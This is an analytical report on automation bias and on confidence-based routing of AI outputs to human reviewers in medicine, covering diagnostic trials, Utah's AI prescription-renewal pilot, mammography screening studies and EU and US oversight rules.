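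### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

Language models write fluent reasons for their answers, which might make wrong answers harder to reject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

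Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. These figures average all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the three altered ones was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger.

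The trial had no group that worked without advice. A physician who gets a case wrong after reading a flawed recommendation might also have got it wrong unaided, so the 28 points combine the harm of bad advice with the absence of good advice. Other work suggests that the harm is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided.

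*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how often specialists notice errors that a model makes by itself. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and all of them diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a CT or MRI image. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

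| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

("Followed" means that the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or the first on its list. The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.)

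Radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses in two of the formats but only a minority in the third, the ranked list. They followed wrong advice most often when it was the list's first entry, even though a list looks more cautious because it shows alternatives. However, the formats were wrong on different cases, and the list's extra errors may have been more tempting.

### Evidence against a large effect

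Experienced physicians sometimes stay accurate when an AI tool is wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers in plain language. Laypeople's accuracy improved by about 13% when the tool was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did.

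A good deal of evidence also suggests that clinicians trust models too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial with 50 physicians, found no significant benefit from access to a language model. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians with access must have disregarded much good advice. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find such *algorithm aversion*, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

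These findings can all be true, because a person may follow a model too often when it is wrong and too rarely when it is right. Much probably depends on how easily the reader can check the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. A physician can check a diagnosis against a photograph of a rash, but has to read all of a 60-page record to check that a summary leaves nothing out.

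Errors were more common in all of these trials than they would be among answers accepted by a good gate. In the mammography study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the affected group of the Pakistani trial, as were at least a fifth of the diagnoses in the radiology trial. A clinician who signs accepted answers might see an error once in 50 cases. People probably check less when errors are that rare, so the trials probably understate the bias, but the size of the effect at a 2% error rate is unknown.

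### Showing the confidence score to the reviewer

Software could show reviewers the model's confidence so that they know which answers to check more carefully. This can help only a little with accepted cases, since their scores are all above the threshold. It helps only if right answers still tend to score higher than wrong ones within that narrow range, and they may not. In the brain MRI study, Gemma-4-12B was as confident in its mistaken "tumor" answers as in its correct ones.

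A miscalibrated score can mislead even a reviewer who reasons perfectly. Take a yes-or-no question, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, and a model whose mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. The two disagree, and the screen shows a confidence of 95%. If that number is accurate, the odds that the model is the one in the right are

(0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80) = 4.75

or 83%, and the reviewer should give way. Now suppose that only 75% of such answers are right, about the rate for the aligned Mistral-7B's answers above 0.95 in Huang and colleagues' test. The odds are then (0.75 × 0.20) ÷ (0.25 × 0.80) = 0.75, or 43%, and the reviewer should not give way. Reviewers who believe the displayed number will abandon their own answer in exactly the cases where they were more likely to be right.

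In 2024, Jingshu Li and colleagues found in experiments that miscalibrated confidence made people rely on a model less appropriately, and that people had trouble detecting the miscalibration. Telling them about it did not improve their decisions, because they then trusted the model too little. It is better to correct the confidence score before anyone sees it, using labeled cases from the same clinic.

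A model's output can also raise a reader's confidence without prompting a closer look. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms after seeing an image model's assessment. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI over their first judgment.

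### Training, explanations and deciding first

Training people about the bias is the cheapest remedy, but the evidence that it works is weak. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped somewhat. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, standard warnings about fallibility did not meaningfully change medical students' diagnoses, according to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*. Those students already gave ChatGPT's advice little weight, so there was less bias for a warning to correct. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a clearer failure of warnings, in which clinicians followed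 wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning does not seem to have helped radiologists catch more of GPT-4's errors. The radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% without it. The reasoning may instead have helped by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also correct slightly more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning, but the advantage of that format remained after a statistical adjustment for this. The study's figures therefore only partly support the conclusion Spitzer and colleagues draw from the format's success, that explanations might let a reviewer spot the faulty step.

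Explanations can make less experienced readers less accurate. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. In the 2023 *JAMA* trial, heat maps showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points of accuracy lost, a gain that could be due to chance.

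Some evidence supports asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the model's. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more, even when they were physicians and the answer came with an explanation. But Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no gain in accuracy from answering first. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a customized GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, compared with 75% without the model. The 3-point difference was not significant, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points in favor of answering first to 7.6 points in favor of seeing the model's analysis first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the analysis first scored significantly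 higher, by 8.9 points.

The two results are consistent if deciding first makes people resist all advice, good and bad. GPT-4 alone scored about 87% on Everett and colleagues' cases, and nobody had planted errors in its output, so deferring to it usually helped. Deferring would also usually help when a gate's accepted answers are 98% right. Deciding first is valuable for the other 2%, but it requires the clinician to do the whole case again, which cancels most of the reduction in work that the gate was meant to provide.

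Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician's answer can bias the model. In a sample of cases, the model's diagnoses included all three of the clinician's 3% of the time when it analyzed the case first, and 48% of the time when it had read the clinician's answer first. Software that asks the clinician to go first should therefore get the model's answer without showing it the clinician's. Otherwise, the model's agreement is little evidence that the clinician is right.

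### Auditing a random sample of accepted cases

Deciding every accepted case independently costs too much, but a clinic can do it for a random sample. Suppose physicians audit 150 accepted cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of that would be (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) = 0.0198

so the clinic can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. With one error in the 150 the upper limit is 3.1%, and with two it is 4.1%. To get the limit down to 0.5%, the clinic would need 598 audited cases without an error.

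A 2% limit may be too loose for serious mistakes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models. They found that 1.47% of the sentences contained invented information, and 44% of those inventions could have affected the patient's diagnosis or care, so about 0.65% of sentences were seriously wrong. If such errors are scattered at random, an audit of 150 sentences would miss them all 38% of the time.

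The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every error, but an auditor who sees the model's answer is open to the same bias as the clinician who signed it. If auditors catch a share d of the errors, an audit that finds no errors in 150 cases shows only that p is below 0.0198 ÷ d. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion. If auditors caught errors at that rate, the limit would rise from 2% to 4.4%. The inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, a rate that would raise the limit to 10%.

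Auditors should therefore decide each case before seeing the model's answer. A clinic could also estimate d directly by inserting a few known errors among the accepted answers and counting how many the signing clinicians catch. It would have to intercept the missed errors before anyone acted on them.

An audit measures the error rate but corrects few of the errors. In the example with eight errors among 400 accepted answers, auditing 150 answers finds three errors on average and leaves the other five uncorrected. Audits are mainly useful for showing when the threshold is too low, or when the model has changed, before many more patients are affected.

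### Loss of skill

When a model handles the easy cases, people lose practice they might need to maintain their skills. The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where the AI was an image model. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced AI that marks possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

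The endoscopists still did every procedure, while a specialist who receives only deferred cases no longer sees the ones the model accepts. It is not clear whether this is worse, because the specialist gets less practice but has no model to rely on for the deferred cases. For trainees, there is more speculation than data. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes warnings that trainees may stop generating their own diagnoses, but most of these warnings come from opinion pieces and surveys.

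Loss of skill would also lower the threshold. In the earlier example, reviewers got 10% of deferred cases wrong and the threshold was 0.85. If their error rate rises to 15%, the threshold falls to 0.80. The system then sends them fewer cases, so they get even less practice. An operator who refits the threshold periodically would see each reduction as a reasonable response to the latest data. Blind audits could slow this decline because they return some routine cases to the specialists.

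### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Paragraph 4(b) on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. These people must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. The article doesn't require a person to check every decision, except that two people must confirm a result from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it.

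Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias is the first rule in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They see two weaknesses in it. The duty falls on the provider, but the bias also depends on things the deployer controls, such as how the organization arranges the work. The duty is also hard to enforce, because showing that a reviewer was biased requires knowing the right answer, and for many decisions nobody knows it. They suggest that the technical standards under the act should refer to current research on the bias. The trials of training and warnings raise a more basic doubt about whether awareness changes what people do.

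Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed it. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the act itself lists as high-risk, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that the later date covers medical devices.

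Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A hospital could therefore keep using an older gate without meeting Article 14, at least until a significant redesign. The same regulation also softened the separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support it.

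The rules for medical devices may change again. Hogan Lovells describes a proposal under which only the EU's medical device law would apply to them directly, and the Commission could add human oversight requirements to that law. The firm expects significant parts of the AI Act's requirements to return through that law.

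## Medical deployments that send uncertain cases to clinicians

Utah's pilot with Doctronic is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions without a physician checking each one first. The system recommends renewal for some requests and passes the others to a physician. During the pilot's first phase, physicians also check the recommended renewals, so the results show how often they object to a renewal the system would have made on its own.

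### From request to renewal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, describes how Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. A patient who has run out of a blood-pressure drug, for example, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle. The software matches the name on the label to the patient, then checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and lab tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, a 30-, 60- or 90-day prescription goes to a pharmacy. The software can't change a dose or start a new drug.

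If the software can't match the name or read the label, the request doesn't reach a pharmacy or a physician, and the patient gets an address for technical support. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the system handles about 190 drugs, excluding controlled substances, injectables, short antibiotic courses and drugs that need routine lab monitoring. The last exclusion seems inconsistent with the memo's proposal to require current lab values before the system renews the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone, since all four drugs were on the list. Health law scholar Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah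 is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the other drugs low-risk.

### Does the system escalate by confidence?

The published terms do not show that the system sends cases to clinicians because its confidence is low. Besides its hard stops, the agreement lists three automatic triggers, none of which is a confidence score: clinical complexity above a preset level, conflicting information, and signs of a complication from the drug.

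The memo comes closest, mentioning automated escalation "where clinical uncertainty is detected", but it doesn't explain how the system detects uncertainty. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* again describes agreed thresholds for complexity. Doctronic may well compute a confidence score internally, but the agreement doesn't require the company to report it, and the state has no stated threshold to raise if too many errors get through.

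The state can add rules instead. Under the memo's proposal, the system would ask every patient on one of the three blood thinners about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and any recent or planned procedure. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. The rule depends on patients noticing and reporting their symptoms.

### The first five months, per 100 requests

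The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. For the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a lab result. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Per 100 requests, that gives:

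| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| System escalated | 19.3 | 8.7 | 28 |

Without physician review, coverage would have been 72%, and physicians would have disagreed with 9% of the accepted answers. For every 1,000 requests, pharmacies would have received about 65 prescriptions that a physician would have held back for more information.

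The escalation rules clearly do some work. Physicians saw a reason for human attention in about 26 of every 100 requests, and the system had escalated 19 of those, or three-quarters. It also let through 88% of the requests that physicians thought needed no escalation. (The comparison is rough, because wanting more information about a renewal isn't quite the same judgment as calling an escalation appropriate.)

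Physicians would have to read the 72 recommended renewals to find 6.5 they would question, which is 11 reviews for each objection. By Chow's rule, reviewing is worthwhile if the average harm from sending out a prescription they would question is more than 11 times the burden of a review. The harm is probably below that threshold for an allergy tablet but could easily exceed it for a blood thinner, which is an argument for deciding drug by drug when to stop reviewing.

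Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that a second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and that at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. That would leave about two questionable renewals per 100 requests instead of 6.5. But this procedure can only raise the approval rate, because second physicians reviewed only the cases where the first had objected. If they had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 3% of them, they would have added about two questionable renewals per 100 requests, roughly doubling the total.

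The sample is also small, which Fierce Healthcare notes as a limitation. The first phase originally covered 250 patients. If the results came from 250 requests, the system would have recommended about 180 renewals and physicians would have questioned 16 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate would then be about 5.5% to 14%.

### What happens if the company loosens the rules

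Physicians found some of the escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests in response. If the system also approved exactly those requests, 8.7 in every 100, coverage would rise to almost 81% with no loss of safety, but it would need some way to tell them apart from the 19.3 that physicians wanted to see.

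The ranking problem also arises here, and the system may have no score to rank requests by. If it has none, and the looser rules release ten of the 28 escalated requests at random, about seven of those ten would be requests that deserved a physician. The share of questionable renewals among accepted ones would rise from 9% to 16%.

The state doesn't seem to be in a hurry to reduce escalations. In its data sheet, as quoted by TechTarget, it calls overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome." In its FAQ, it says the agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. But a company that sells quick renewals presumably still prefers to complete them.

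### Why 91% agreement is weak evidence of safety

The physicians who reviewed the cases worked for Doctronic and saw the system's recommendation before judging it. Their employer's interest and automation bias are both reasons to discount the agreement rate.

Another problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a diagnosis, the reviewer had no way to know. The state's memo notes that a prescription record leaves out recent lab values, blood pressure, hospital stays, and diagnoses that a patient may not volunteer. It gives the example of a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant. The physician could therefore agree with a wrong recommendation to renew, because both the physician and the system relied on the same incomplete information.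 A better test would have clinicians interview a sample of patients again, or compare the AI's notes with full medical records.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, offers the benchmark that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This is reassuring about borderline cases, on which any two physicians may differ, but the kinds of disagreement can vary even when the rates are equal. Two physicians might differ over whether a six-month-old lab result is recent enough, while the system might occasionally renew a drug that no physician would renew.

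The safety evidence is reassuring but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases in which physicians and the system disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Because it rated only disagreements, the ratings would not include errors that the physician also missed. A physician was also still approving every renewal, so the lack of reported harm is weak evidence of how the system would perform alone. An outside team tried to trick the system and found vulnerabilities, but the office judged that existing safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

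Harm that appears after a renewal could be hard to trace. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that when Doctronic renews a prescription, the doctor who wrote it may never find out. The company sends the renewal to Surescripts but leaves it to patients to tell their doctors.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the program. Its members complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that each refill is a separate clinical decision that requires someone to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. They wrote that patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

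The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. They also cited the system's questions about side effects, interactions and effectiveness, and invited the board to review the data with them.

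The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Physician approval of every renewal addresses a complaint about the first phase, but the board also objected to the pilot's move toward renewals without prior approval. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish this, and it wanted evaluators to look for missed problems, wrongly denied refills, and differences between groups of patients.

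The state also has a reasonable case. The memo argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A covering doctor may approve a queue of refill requests with little individual review, telehealth services renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's records. The system should therefore be compared with the care people actually get, which for some is a missed refill. The memo concedes the argument's main weakness, that missing information matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

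The memo recommended a compromise on medical records. Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and note the reason if they declined, but it would not have to refuse them a renewal. The memo also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The clause matters for the deferral rule as well as for fairness to patients, because a company that can be held liable for its errors has more reason to escalate doubtful cases.

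### The pilot in late 2026

The state has since changed the conditions for leaving the first phase. Originally the whole system would advance after 250 cases. Each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, plus approval from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to the office's FAQ. This is an improvement because under the old rule, blood thinners could have advanced after a handful of cases if most of the 250 were for blood-pressure pills. If physicians find no serious errors in a group's 250 prescriptions, the serious error rate in that group is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, provided that physicians recognize such errors. The office has also removed two drugs, flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

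Accounts of the second phase differ. According to the agreement and the state's April letter, physicians review every renewal after the prescription goes out. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If physicians would question 9% of 1,000 renewals, a full review would find about 90 of them, and a 10% sample would find about nine.

In the third phase, physicians would check 5–10% of renewals each month. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals a month and 0.5% contain a serious error. The system would make five serious errors a month, and the audit would find one every two to four months on average.

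An independent review has begun, and the state's slides list third-party validation of the reported data among the improvements, but they give no results. The agreement's twelve-month term ended in October 2026. According to the FAQ, which covers pilots the state added that month, the office had yet to decide whether to continue the agreement.

The program has grown to include three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans or medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). In one, Nolla Health's system writes first prescriptions, not just renewals, for acne creams and gels. It chooses among preapproved treatments using facial images and structured clinical data (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.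 For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The other two pilots, August AI's prescription refills and Expect Fitness's pelvic floor therapy, had not started by early October.

These systems also rely on fixed rules. Nolla's system must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Legion Health's system, which renews psychiatric drugs, hands the case to a clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

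For pilots that start new treatments, the FAQ requires that physicians and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and that the system has not missed a single hard stop. Doctronic's pilot has different terms, but whether its results would meet the 95% threshold depends on how agreement is counted, because one count gives 91% and another gives 97%.

### Breast screening: what a well-tested gate looks like

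The strongest evidence for routing patients by a model's score comes from mammography, which uses image models rather than language models. In many European screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram but find no cancer in well over 99% of the women, so routing could save a lot of reading.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany's national screening program between 2021 and 2023. The model labeled the least suspicious examinations "normal" and left the middle range unlabeled. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations unremarkable, a "safety net" alert prompted a second look. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose whether to use the software.

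MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden with about 106,000 women, tested using an AI model's score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms that the model scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Hernström and colleagues published the detection results in 2025.

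| | PRAIM: standard | PRAIM: with AI | MASAI: standard | MASAI: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 202,355 | 260,739 | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 19 | 21 |

Both programs found more cancers with little change in the number of women called back for more tests. In MASAI, radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. PRAIM's comparison is weaker because radiologists chose when to use the software and could see the model's label before choosing. PRAIM adjusted for this statistically, but only randomization, as in MASAI, removes the problem.

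PRAIM's safety net is close to the practice of having clinicians decide before they see the model's output. The alert appeared only after the radiologist had reached a judgment, and only when the model's result strongly conflicted with it. It led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the model had labeled normal. The study had no follow-up to count cancers that both the radiologists and the model missed.

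MASAI did follow up on interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Counting them is the closest this field comes to counting the errors a gate has let through. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse on this measure. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, or no difference.

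Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and the share of healthy women whom screening cleared stayed at 98.5%. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up in the following two years, so most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms in that time. Some would probably have grown and been harder to treat at the next screening, and others might never have done any harm.

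At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram in both studies, so these results do not show that a model can clear patients alone. An "accepted" case in MASAI got one reading instead of two, which removes much less human review than sending a prescription to a pharmacy before anyone has reviewed it.

### Why the screening results don't carry over to language models

A screening model repeats one task, checking a mammogram for signs of cancer, hundreds of thousands of times, but the Utah system's task differs for each of its 190 or so drugs. Whether to renew a thyroid pill depends on a hormone level, while whether to renew a blood thinner depends on bleeding and kidney function. Because an overall agreement rate combines all the drugs, results for common ones can hide a serious weakness in a rare one, much as the average in Shrestha and Kim's test on drug labels hid the results for pediatric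 extractions.

Screening decisions can also be checked against later evidence. A biopsy settles the positive cases, and two years of follow-up, aided by cancer registries, settle most of the negative ones. For a renewal, the nearest equivalent is a physician's opinion, and nobody systematically records whether the patient would have done better on another drug. Researchers could still compare blood pressure before and after a year of AI renewals, or count hospital admissions for bleeding among people on blood thinners, but such admissions are rare, so a study would need many patients. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to narrow the interval-cancer ratio to between 0.65 and 1.18, and 250 prescriptions per drug group will give a far less precise estimate.

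The third advantage is that an operator can set a threshold on the score and check it on local patients. MASAI's designers knew roughly what share of examinations would get a 10, and so how many second readings to plan for. A threshold that works at one site doesn't always work at another. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, found that a vendor's preset threshold would have recalled far too many women at a UK center, and that a threshold chosen on local scans reduced the number. A software update on the mammography machines then shifted the scores. The center could discover all this because it had past scans with known outcomes and a threshold to adjust, both of which a clinic lacks when it deploys a language model with an unpublished measure of complexity.

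A language-model deployment could similarly start with one drug and one measurable outcome, log a confidence score for each decision even if the score isn't used yet, and compare the scores with what later happens to the patients. Utah's switch to separate counts for each drug group is a small step in this direction.

### Penda Health: alerts by severity

At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians make every decision and a language model flags possible problems. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the system, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. It runs on GPT-4o and reads the record as the clinician fills it in. A green signal means no concern, yellow marks a moderate concern that the clinician may review, and red marks a possible safety problem that the clinician must review before continuing. The clinician can still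 overrule the model.

The study compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the records of a sample of visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. The share of patients who later reported not feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, carried out the study with Penda.

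The gate here depends on severity, so the system alerts the clinician to a possible dangerous problem even when its confidence is low, but not to a trivial problem it detects with high confidence. When a confidence gate misses a problem, the wrong answer takes effect. Here, the light stays green and the clinician carries on as they would have without the system, unless the green light makes them less careful.

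Clinicians had to learn to use the alerts, and early on they left many red ones unresolved. After Penda added coaching and made the tool fit the work better, the share of their visits that ended with a red rating fell to about 20%, compared with about 40% among clinicians who did not see the alerts. Both figures come from the model's ratings, so they measure agreement with the model. The independent ratings are better evidence that care improved.

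### Diagnostic conversations under supervision

Another approach limits what the model may tell patients directly. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at Google tested a system called guardrailed AMIE, which interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It writes up the history, a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A physician edits and approves these before the patient sees any of them.

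The researchers compared the system with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians working under the same restriction, using 60 scenarios with actors as patients. The AI took more complete histories and wrote better summaries, and its proposed diagnoses and plans got higher ratings. Supervising physicians needed about 40% less time than physicians in earlier research had needed for a whole consultation.

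A physician reviews every case (universal review), so the system saves time by shortening reviews, whereas a confidence gate skips some of them. The two could be combined, for instance by having the system flag the parts of a plan it is least sure of. The system shares a weakness with Utah's first phase, because the supervisor sees the AI's conclusion and reads its account of the conversation, which won't include questions the AI never asked. The clinicians in the comparison group were also doing an unfamiliar task, since they don't normally take a history and then withhold their advice. Real patients, who may ramble or leave things out, could be harder to interview than actors with a script.

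### What US device rules ask about uncertainty

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended that such software show the professional what is known and unknown about the case, including missing or unexpected input data. This recommendation covers incomplete notes but not confidence scores. The agency loosened other parts of the guidance in January 2026.

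In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI software that does count as a device. The agency asks manufacturers to report performance with confidence intervals, including results for subgroups of patients, and to explain the device's limitations to users. These intervals describe uncertainty about average performance. A device can have a sensitivity of 90%, plus or minus 2 points, without indicating which answers belong to the other 10%. Neither document sets a maximum calibration error or a limit on the error rate among accepted answers, so a manufacturer could follow both and still sell a gate whose scores don't rank answers well.

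It is unclear how these rules apply in Utah. The exemption for professional software fits poorly when a system deals with patients directly and no physician reviews the result first. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether the company needed the FDA's permission before starting. The state says its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, the companies' agreements with the state determine when these systems must hand a case to a physician.

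## Legal work and public decisions

Well before they had language models, lawyers used software to choose which documents to leave unread. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, and a large company may have millions of emails and files to search. A model therefore scores each document by how likely it is to be *responsive*, or to fit the demand, and people read only the documents that score above a cutoff. This is the closest legal equivalent of a deferral gate, and lawyers have long argued about how to check it.

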